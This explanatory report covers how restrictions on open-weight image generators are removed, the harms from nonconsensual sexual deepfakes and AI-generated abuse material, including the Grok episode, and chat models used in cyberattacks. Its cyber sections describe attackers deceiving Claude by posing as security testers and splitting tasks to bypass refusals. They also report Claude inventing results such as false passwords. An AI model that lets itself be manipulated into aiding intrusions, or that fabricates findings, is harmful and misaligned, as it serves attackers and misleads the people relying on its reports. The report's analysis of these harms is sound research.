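Governments have so far done little about weights that are already public. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have mostly affected law-abiding businesses. In the autumn, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Regulators could easily recognise a dedicated hacking tool under such a rule, but a general model that writes ordinary software and can also write malware is much harder to classify. Once its weights are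 online, it is also too late to block their export. Courts can still punish people who use the model to commit crimes, if investigators can find them without a provider's records.

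## Why are restrictions on image generators easy to remove?

A chat model can decline a request, but a typical open-weight image generator turns every prompt into a picture, so its developer has to restrict it in other ways. Anyone who has the weights can leave out some of these restrictions and undo the rest with a little extra training.

### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators use a method called *diffusion*, which Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, summarise. It works roughly like this:

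1. A training program takes a picture with a caption and adds random noise, like the speckle on a badly tuned television.
2. The model learns to predict that noise from the speckled picture and the caption. Subtracting the noise brings the picture back.
3. When someone later types a prompt, part of the system turns the words into numbers that guide the model.
4. The model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture that fits the prompt appears.

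Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(*x*, *c*)‖², where ε is the noise the program added and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it from the noisy picture *x* and the caption *c*. The formula is the same whether the picture shows a lighthouse or a naked person, so the same procedure can teach a model a subject that its developer left out or removed.

A developer can restrict the system in four places:

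| Where the restriction sits | How it works | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes unwanted pictures before training | Train the model on such pictures |
| The trained model | Further training weakens its ability to draw a subject | Reverse this with more training |
| The prompt | A filter blocks certain words or requests | Run the model without the filter |
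| The finished picture | A second model checks the picture before the user sees it | Leave out the check |

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted generator in April 2022. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the finished pictures, and could suspend users. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

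### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model with public weights. The company announced a controlled release to researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model publicly 12 days later. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the developers added a filter for generated images only three days before the public release.

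The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that fits it. It compared each finished picture with 17 forbidden concepts, using a standard measure of similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* is the list for the picture and *b* is the list for one concept. If the similarity exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black image. Three more concepts, all describing children, lowered the other thresholds, which made the filter stricter.

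Stability AI published the lists of numbers but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues tried likely words and recovered 15 of the 17 exactly, then found very close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the filter didn't screen for violence. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden.

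Anyone running the model could switch the filter off, so a better one wouldn't have changed much. Few people who adapt these models for sexual or other restricted uses keep the filter. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites where people share image models, looking for models advertised for uses that at least one major site restricts. They found 1,141 complete models, of which 45 included the standard filter. Eight of those 45 came with instructions for turning it off.

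### Filtering the training pictures

Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures before training would probably work much better than any output filter. Stability AI filtered adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the model. Kamachee and colleagues quote one on Reddit who said people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images, and another who complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists.

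The company seems to have let sexual material back into the training data for its next major version, released in July 2023. It didn't disclose this in its technical report, so Kamachee and colleagues inferred it from how people used the model. On Civitai, the most popular site for sharing such models, they counted 37,075 variants tagged as sexual that were based on the first versions, 186 based on the filtered version and 19,015 based on its successor.

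Most of the drop to 186 may reflect how few people used version 2 for anything, rather than the success of filtering. The first versions had 49 sexual variants for every 100 non-sexual ones, while version 2 had 20. That works out at about 76,000 non-sexual variants of the first versions and only about 930 of version 2. Filtering may have caused some of that unpopularity, since people who wanted sexual images had less reason to build tools for the model. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or users' tastes may also have contributed to the drop.

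Filtering can also fail if a developer does it badly. The developer of one widely used open-weight video generator reported screening all its training data for sexual content, yet people share many sexual variants of that model. The developer published too little about its filter for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web. Stability AI had helped fund the list's development, according to 404 Media. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, revealed that the list included images of child sexual abuse, a worse problem than the legal pornography in the training data.

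The Observatory found them by computing a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image it checked and comparing it with the hashes of known abuse images. It identified at least 1,008, according to The Decoder. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) explains that the true number was probably higher because the Observatory checked only part of the list. Hash matching also misses abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

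The thousand images were only about one in five million of the total, so they may have added little to what the models could draw, but they were illegal records of real abuse. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and urged sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards. LAION, the organisation behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. That didn't change models already trained on the original, and people still use those models.

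### Small files that teach a new subject

People rarely need to retrain a whole image model to add something to it. Most use an *add-on*, a small file that changes what the model draws. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small correction to them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*W* is a table of the model's weights, and *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 10 and *A* is 10 by 1,000, they hold 20,000 in total, or 2% as many. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, and the file containing them is small enough to share easily.

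Most add-ons are harmless, such as those for drawing in the style of old railway posters or keeping a comic-book character consistent from page to page. But an add-on can just as easily teach the model a real person's face. Hawkins and colleagues found creators who said they had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a tutorial advertising training in 15 minutes on a home computer.

An add-on makes it easy to restore a subject that a developer has removed from an image generator. The model can already render light, skin, fabric and perspective, so the add-on only has to supply the missing subject. Others can then download the result, as they can with language models stripped of their restrictions.

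Of the 23,947 models that Wang and colleagues found for restricted purposes, 22,806 were add-ons. The total counts copies and different versions separately, and many of the models would be legal in many countries. About three quarters were for sexual content of some kind, 38% were for copyrighted characters and similar material, and some were for both.

The add-ons may not make the underlying models much more likely to draw forbidden things, because many of those models had few limits to begin with. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models they had found, and an AI judge rated the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. The pictures averaged 3.4 on the subjects the models were made for. Pictures from the general models they were built on averaged 3.1, though across a wider range of prompts. For someone who wants pictures of one particular person, an add-on makes a far bigger difference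 than these averages indicate.

### Erasing a subject from a finished model

A developer who can't afford to train a new model on filtered data can try *concept erasure*, further training meant to remove one subject without changing anything else. It is the image version of the unlearning tried on language models. According to *VisualErase* (2026), early methods weakened the model's response to a particular prompt or edited the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. Later methods covered more wordings and trained the model to resist prompts designed to bring the subject back.

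An erasure method that targets the words for a subject may leave the model's ability to draw it mostly intact. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) explains that some methods depend so heavily on the prompts used during erasure that a related request in different words can bring the subject back. If a developer erases "violin" this way, the model may still draw one when a user describes the instrument without naming it.

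Further training is a harder test. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used Van Gogh's style as a harmless stand-in. The researchers erased the style from an early version of Stable Diffusion with six methods, then trained an add-on for each erased model on pictures in that style. They measured how often a detector failed to find the style in each model's pictures, so 100% would mean complete erasure.

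After only 100 training steps, five of the six methods scored between 0% and 18.5%, including one that had started at 99%. The sixth, AdvUnlearn, fell only from 92% to 72.5%, so erasure methods differ a lot in how well they last. But the test stopped at 100 steps, and someone who wanted the style back could keep training. The paper suggests that quick restoration could be useful if a developer no longer needs to block a subject.

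Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn harmless subjects. That is promising, but similar defenses for language models proved weaker than claimed when outsiders chose the attacks. Developers don't seem to run such tests. None of the makers of ten popular open-weight video generators reported checking what their model would produce after someone trained it on sexual material.

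### Add-ons for real people

The best count of add-ons for making pictures of real people comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to the end of 2024. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRA add-ons. The first appeared in November 2022, when the site opened. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400.

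The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely downloaded ones. Of these, 2,083 were for depicting an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. The researchers found no mention of the person having consented in any of the descriptions they examined.

Not all the subjects were famous. One woman tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts supplied the models. About half of them had uploaded just one model, though one account had uploaded 975.

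For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, so they couldn't measure how many of the models produced sexual images. The tags offer only hints, with about 15% of the "Celebrity" models tagged "sexy" and far fewer given an explicit tag. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet, but its rules didn't clearly ban models that could make such pictures elsewhere. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, as they are for language models stripped of their restrictions.

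Some people paid for custom models through Civitai, which let users offer rewards for things they wanted made. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for add-ons and similar tools, and 323 were for depictions of real people.

### What the bans achieved

Payment companies seem to have done more than the sites' own rules to change this. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, it banned models designed to depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. A smaller rival, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models that summer, also because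 of pressure from payment companies.

Users had begun copying the models before the ban took effect. They uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, although the site's rules prohibit depicting people without consent. Kamachee and colleagues note that some models stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

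Other copies remained available after the original site removed the models. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that people could still get through an archive after Civitai had removed them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed links to sexual image models that users had posted on the forum 4chan. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and the original site had deleted 63% of the models there at least once.

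By May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models for depicting real people across all eight sites. That is a tiny fraction of the Oxford figure, but they searched for words associated with forbidden uses, which could easily miss an add-on named only after a person. The ban probably made such models much harder to find, though we can't tell from these two counts by how much.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that making something harder to find is worthwhile even if determined people still get it. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Many people who make sexual images of others without consent are teenagers with little technical skill, so a small obstacle may well stop some of them. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone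 who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative.

### Hosted generators

A hosted image service can have all four kinds of restriction. Its users can't switch any of them off, but the provider can, and it can also tighten them within hours. On the day 404 Media published an investigation into Civitai, the site changed its hosted generator to block prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. When a separate content filter annoyed users, Civitai told them that it had found another company that might run the generator, and that sexual images could be back "as soon as tomorrow".

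Some hosted tools have hardly any restrictions. In June 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools that people had put on Hugging Face's servers. Seven complied with a plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the tools the group audited checked their finished pictures. Wang and colleagues also found two companies renting out access to 3,930 of the models on their list, so customers didn't need a computer that could run them.

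AI Forensics recommends that Hugging Face add filters to every image tool on its servers, which it could do without the cooperation of the tools' makers. Large companies already filter their own services. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* contrasts the tools in the audit with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which have safeguards meant to block requests to undress people. The Storm-2139 network and Gemini users on Reddit have shown that such safeguards can fail. A provider can also choose weak limits. Grok's image editor was a hosted service when people used it for weeks around the start of 2026 to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent.

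## What harm has come from image generators without effective restrictions?

A fake sexual image of a real person can do harm as soon as other people see it, so it is easier to connect an image generator to harm than to connect a chat model to a crime. If the picture is AI-generated, someone used a model to make it, which meets the first of the three tests for a claim of harm. It is harder to show that someone undid a restriction to make the picture, or that they couldn't have made it with older tools. Most published figures don't measure either.

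### Grok at the turn of the year

Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a picture and it posts the result publicly. Its maker, then called xAI, chose loose limits. In August 2025 the company added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reports. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 article from 404 Media with the headline that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X.

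In late December a new feature made it easy to alter photographs on X, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children. On 31 December X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

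The Times reporters used two AI models to find sexualised images of women, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined a slightly earlier period for the nonprofit AI Forensics.

| Estimate | Images examined | Dates | Share and definition | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
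| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41%, sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65%, sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53%, people in minimal clothing | None |

The estimates are closer than they seem. About four fifths of the images in Bouchaud's 53% appeared to show women. That is 43% of all the images, which is very close to the Times figure.

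None of these totals counts victims. The CCDH classed any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some people were surely joking with their own pictures, and some women appeared many times. But if only a tenth of the Times' 1.8 million images showed a woman who hadn't consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

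The estimate for children is much less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The evidence doesn't support that wording, because the figure is a central estimate and the CCDH's category is broader than the legal one.

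### Weak limits or broken ones?

Users seem to have made most of the public images without undoing any restriction. They asked for what they wanted in a few plain words, and Grok generated it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's own account admitting "lapses in safeguards". X put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

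Some people did work around limits. A January article by 404 Media describes a Telegram channel where people repeatedly jailbroke Grok, and Indicator reports that Telegram users traded tips for generating images. Indicator also cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children. There is no estimate of how many images came from jailbreaks.

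X's response is good evidence that the limits had been too weak. On 8 January it restricted image creation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it said Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's app and website still made sexual content in private. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters later found Grok would sexualise people even when the user said those people hadn't consented.

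The episode therefore fails the second test as a case of jailbreaking, but it is strong evidence of the harm that a provider's weak safeguards can allow. It does fairly well on the third test. *Nudification* apps, which turn a picture of a real person into a false nude or sexual image, already existed, but their users had to find an app, upload a photo and post the result. Grok did all of this in one public reply, often where the woman pictured and her followers would see it.

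A weak safeguard also does much more damage once it is widely known. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold after Musk's post, although nobody has reported that its limits changed on 31 December. Use would probably have grown anyway because the editing feature was new.

Vergnolle argues that the company removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also cites a lawsuit that accuses the company of leaving out standard industry guardrails. Other large companies did have safeguards against such requests.

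### Eleven months of investigation

Authorities in France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil began looking into Grok within days. By early December 2026, neither the British nor the European Union investigation of X had produced a decision.

The UK media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation into X in January. In October it said it had gathered evidence and would now decide whether X had broken its duties to protect people from illegal content. If Ofcom thinks X did, it will publish a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom couldn't investigate images made in the separate Grok app because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots.

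Pressure from Ofcom has still led to changes in that app, and has so far achieved more than penalties. The company, now called SpaceXAI, blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It later blocked people from making or viewing pornographic images with Grok, but only at UK internet addresses. People in the UK can get around this second block by disguising their location.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". She argues that the law required X to assess Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, platforms could leave their riskiest AI features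 out of these reports.

### What the abuse-image figures count

The largest figure for AI-generated child sexual abuse material is the most misleading. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where American companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation on their services. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

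Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that these concerned suspected abuse images in data for training AI, and that they contained no information police could use to find an offender or a victim. They are evidence of a serious problem with the material AI companies collect, but not of what people make with image generators. NCMEC's *Generative AI*, a later version of the same page, instead gives "more than 400,000" reports for 2025, which is still about six times the 2024 figure.

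| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2025 | Reports to NCMEC with any link to generative AI |
| More than 400,000 | 2025 | The same, without Amazon's reports |
| More than 182,000 | 2025 | Reports of people possessing, making or trying to make such material |
| More than 7,000 | 2025 | Reports of people making or possessing it, without the attempts and alterations NCMEC lists separately |
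| 491 | 2025 | Reports to the IWF that contained realistic AI-generated material |
| 4,586 | 2025 | AI-generated images the IWF confirmed |
| 3,440 | 2025 | AI-generated videos the IWF confirmed |
| 6,310 | January–June 2026 | AI-generated images the IWF confirmed |

A report is a notice that something may have happened. One report can contain hundreds of files, and several reports can be about the same picture. More than 30,000 of NCMEC's reports were about users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to make abuse material, and some of those attempts may have failed. Another 145,000 involved using AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt. In 133,000 more, NCMEC couldn't tell how the person had used AI. A company that improves its detection will send more reports even if its users' behavior hasn't changed.

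The IWF's numbers are much smaller, but they count material its analysts have assessed. Reports containing AI-generated material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,440 (The Independent, *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*, 2026). Because the 491 reports contained roughly 8,000 images and videos, a few prolific makers could account for much of the rise.

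IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025 were AI-generated. The charity warns that the number of images isn't the number of children, because some makers produce large sets showing the same child. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, not counting videos.

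The IWF and NCMEC probably both miss a lot of AI-generated material. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked reliably. NCMEC staff have labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023, while the companies that submitted files had flagged only about 11,000. The rise is almost certainly real, because the counts of reports, images and videos have all increased, but none of these counts shows how large the rise really is.

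### Victims and makers

The clearest evidence of harm comes from cases in which investigators have identified the child. By the end of 2025, NCMEC knew of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Offenders also use AI to make new material from pictures of past victims, whose abuse may have ended years ago.

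Surveys show that nudification affects far more people than appear in police cases. Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the US for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said they had been victims, roughly one in eight knew someone who had been, and 2% admitted making such an image. That 2% is only about 24 people, so the survey is weak evidence about who makes these images and why. The survey also misses makers who didn't admit it and victims who don't know that an image of them exists.

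*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of the respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims of fake sexual imagery, and 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share it. Thorn's figure of 6% may be higher because its sample was younger, its survey was later or its questions were worded differently. Both surveys predate the Grok episode.

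Reports from British children themselves are also increasing. Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want a sexual image of themselves blocked online, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing.

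NCMEC says victims have suffered harassment, bullying and psychological harm, sometimes with devastating consequences. It has also seen blackmailers make fake images of children who refused to send real ones. This matters for the third test because children can no longer avoid this kind of blackmail by never taking such pictures.

Other claims about effects are supported by less evidence. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who died by suicide after blackmailers used sexual images to demand money, but it doesn't say how many of those cases involved AI. The IWF says that viewing AI-generated abuse material can make someone more likely to abuse a child in person. It may be right, but researchers can't test that by counting images. They would need to follow offenders over time.

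### Open weights, apps and large services

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of this harm comes from open-weight models, how much from dedicated nudification apps, and how much from large hosted services. Each data source mostly covers one of these three.

NCMEC's reports come overwhelmingly from companies, which can report only what they see on their own services. If someone makes an image on their own computer with an open-weight model, it won't appear in these reports unless they upload it somewhere. The figures therefore understate the role of open-weight models, possibly by a lot.

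The IWF's findings suggest that open-weight models play a large role in the production of child sexual abuse material. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that makers of many of the images used powerful hardware and complicated workflows that can take months to learn. Hosted services require neither, so these makers seem to have run and adapted models themselves. This evidence is indirect, however, and the IWF also found subscription sites where customers could generate images from ready-made models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims.

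Among schoolchildren, dedicated apps seem to matter more than image models that users install themselves. NCMEC is following cases across the US in which people, often classmates, used "nudify" apps to make and spread fake nude images. Someone who can't install an image model can still use an app. The app may run an open-weight model, in which case its images count as harm from both apps and open-weight models.

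Grok, a mainstream service, produced more sexualised images in about a week than specialist sites collect in years. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough, because those videos were explicit and many of Grok's pictures showed women in swimwear. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a large provider can reduce the harm quickly, as X did when it restricted the feature.

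### What the new laws reach

The US, the UK and the EU have passed laws against this material, but the laws apply at different stages. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law can limit the spread of fake images, but it doesn't stop anyone from making them in private. NCMEC runs a separate, older removal service for minors that is also called Take It Down.

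UK law bans not only AI-generated child abuse images but also adapting a model to make them or distributing such a model. Developing a model designed to make realistic images of this kind carries up to five years in prison. The law therefore covers suppliers of adapted models and add-ons, who are far fewer than the users. In early 2026, England and Wales also made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

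Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale, deployment and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for applying the ban. The hardest cases will probably be general image models that people can easily adapt, since a dedicated undressing app is simple to recognise. The ban came before every member state had outlawed the images. AI-generated child abuse imagery was still legal in some EU countries when the IWF published its 2025 figures.

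It is too early to judge what the EU ban will achieve. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still reachable from the EU as the ban took effect, but authorities had hardly had time to act. In the ten-country survey, people in countries that already had relevant laws reported both making fake sexual images and being victims of them, so such laws don't end the practice, though they may still reduce it.

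Enforcement may work best against the companies that bring users to nudification apps. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading on their services. An app's makers can move to another country or reopen under a new name, but they still need customers to find it, and many of those customers are teenagers using an app store or a search engine.

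## Has misuse of chat models led to cyberattacks or violence?

Criminals and spies have used chat models in real cyberattacks, and in several well-documented cases they lied to the model to get its help. Some people who planned or committed violence also used chatbots. But in the best-known violent cases, police and courts have released no evidence that anyone jailbroke a model or removed its restrictions, and the chatbots' answers may not have made much difference.

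The three tests for each case are whether the person used a model, whether someone undid a restriction to get its help, and whether that help changed the outcome.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It banned their accounts as it found them over the next ten days. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

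The operators chose the targets. Claude then explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by how valuable it seemed. The operators stepped in mainly to approve big decisions, such as whether to begin an attack and what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work but doesn't explain how it measured this. In two stages that Anthropic gives as examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and the operator for two to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time would then be about 3–5%, so the estimate must be based on something other than hours.

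The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences, and by giving it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such attacks, the campaign meets the second test.

It is harder to tell how much Claude's help changed the outcome. The group had plenty of money and relied overwhelmingly on free hacking tools, so it could probably have attacked some of the same targets without AI. The best argument that Claude made a difference is that if people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check everything. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work.

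Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic hadn't published technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could use to check their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group didn't believe that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it recommended AI for cyber defence in its report. These are good reasons to be wary of the 80–90% figure, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, because Anthropic could see the requests sent to Claude.

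### Newer cases from the providers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a hacker whose methods and targets pointed to Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever security software detected the hacker's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. The hacker copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

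The evidence that this hacker used AI to do harm is stronger than in the 2025 case, because Anthropic published technical indicators this time and Microsoft had published its own report on one of the methods in July. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the hacker got Claude to cooperate. Some of the work, such as setting up servers and organising email, looks ordinary by itself, so Claude may have done it without any jailbreak.

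Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Some of the hackers also stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others. Using a stolen key counts as undoing a safeguard even if the model never refused anything, because the key gets around the provider's access rules and makes the requests look as if they come from a legitimate customer.

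Anthropic found hacking with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none with Fable or Mythos. This is consistent with Fable 5's safeguards working well. However, Fable 5 was public for only about two months of the period, and criminals who were getting what they needed from another model had little reason to switch.

These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, and it says they aren't typical. A broader Anthropic study covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 (67.3%) had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the study covers only people it caught.

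In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the hackers it had banned were mostly using AI to speed up old methods, and hadn't gained new offensive abilities from its models. The next month, Google reported that a hacker linked to China had got around Gemini's initial refusal to help by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

### Logs from the attackers' own computers

Attackers sometimes leave logs of their AI conversations where investigators can find them. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected many of these logs and reported in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers got past them just by claiming to have permission. One gave up on a restricted model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

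In another case, someone with little understanding of programming asked a model for software that floods a target with internet traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model wrote it. Later messages suggested that the person controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but the person already had the basic program.

That case passes the first two tests, because the person used a model and lied to get its help. It might also pass the third, since the person apparently couldn't have written the program alone. But criminals can already buy this kind of attack, and Cisco Talos doesn't report that this person carried one out.

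Talos found that how much AI helped attackers depended largely on their existing skill. Novices ended up with limited programs that they struggled to improve, while experts built very effective ones. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The companies may disagree partly because Anthropic picked out its most striking cases, while Talos could study only people who had left their logs behind. Neither group is a fair sample of beginners, so we can't tell from these reports how much AI helps a typical beginner.

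### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

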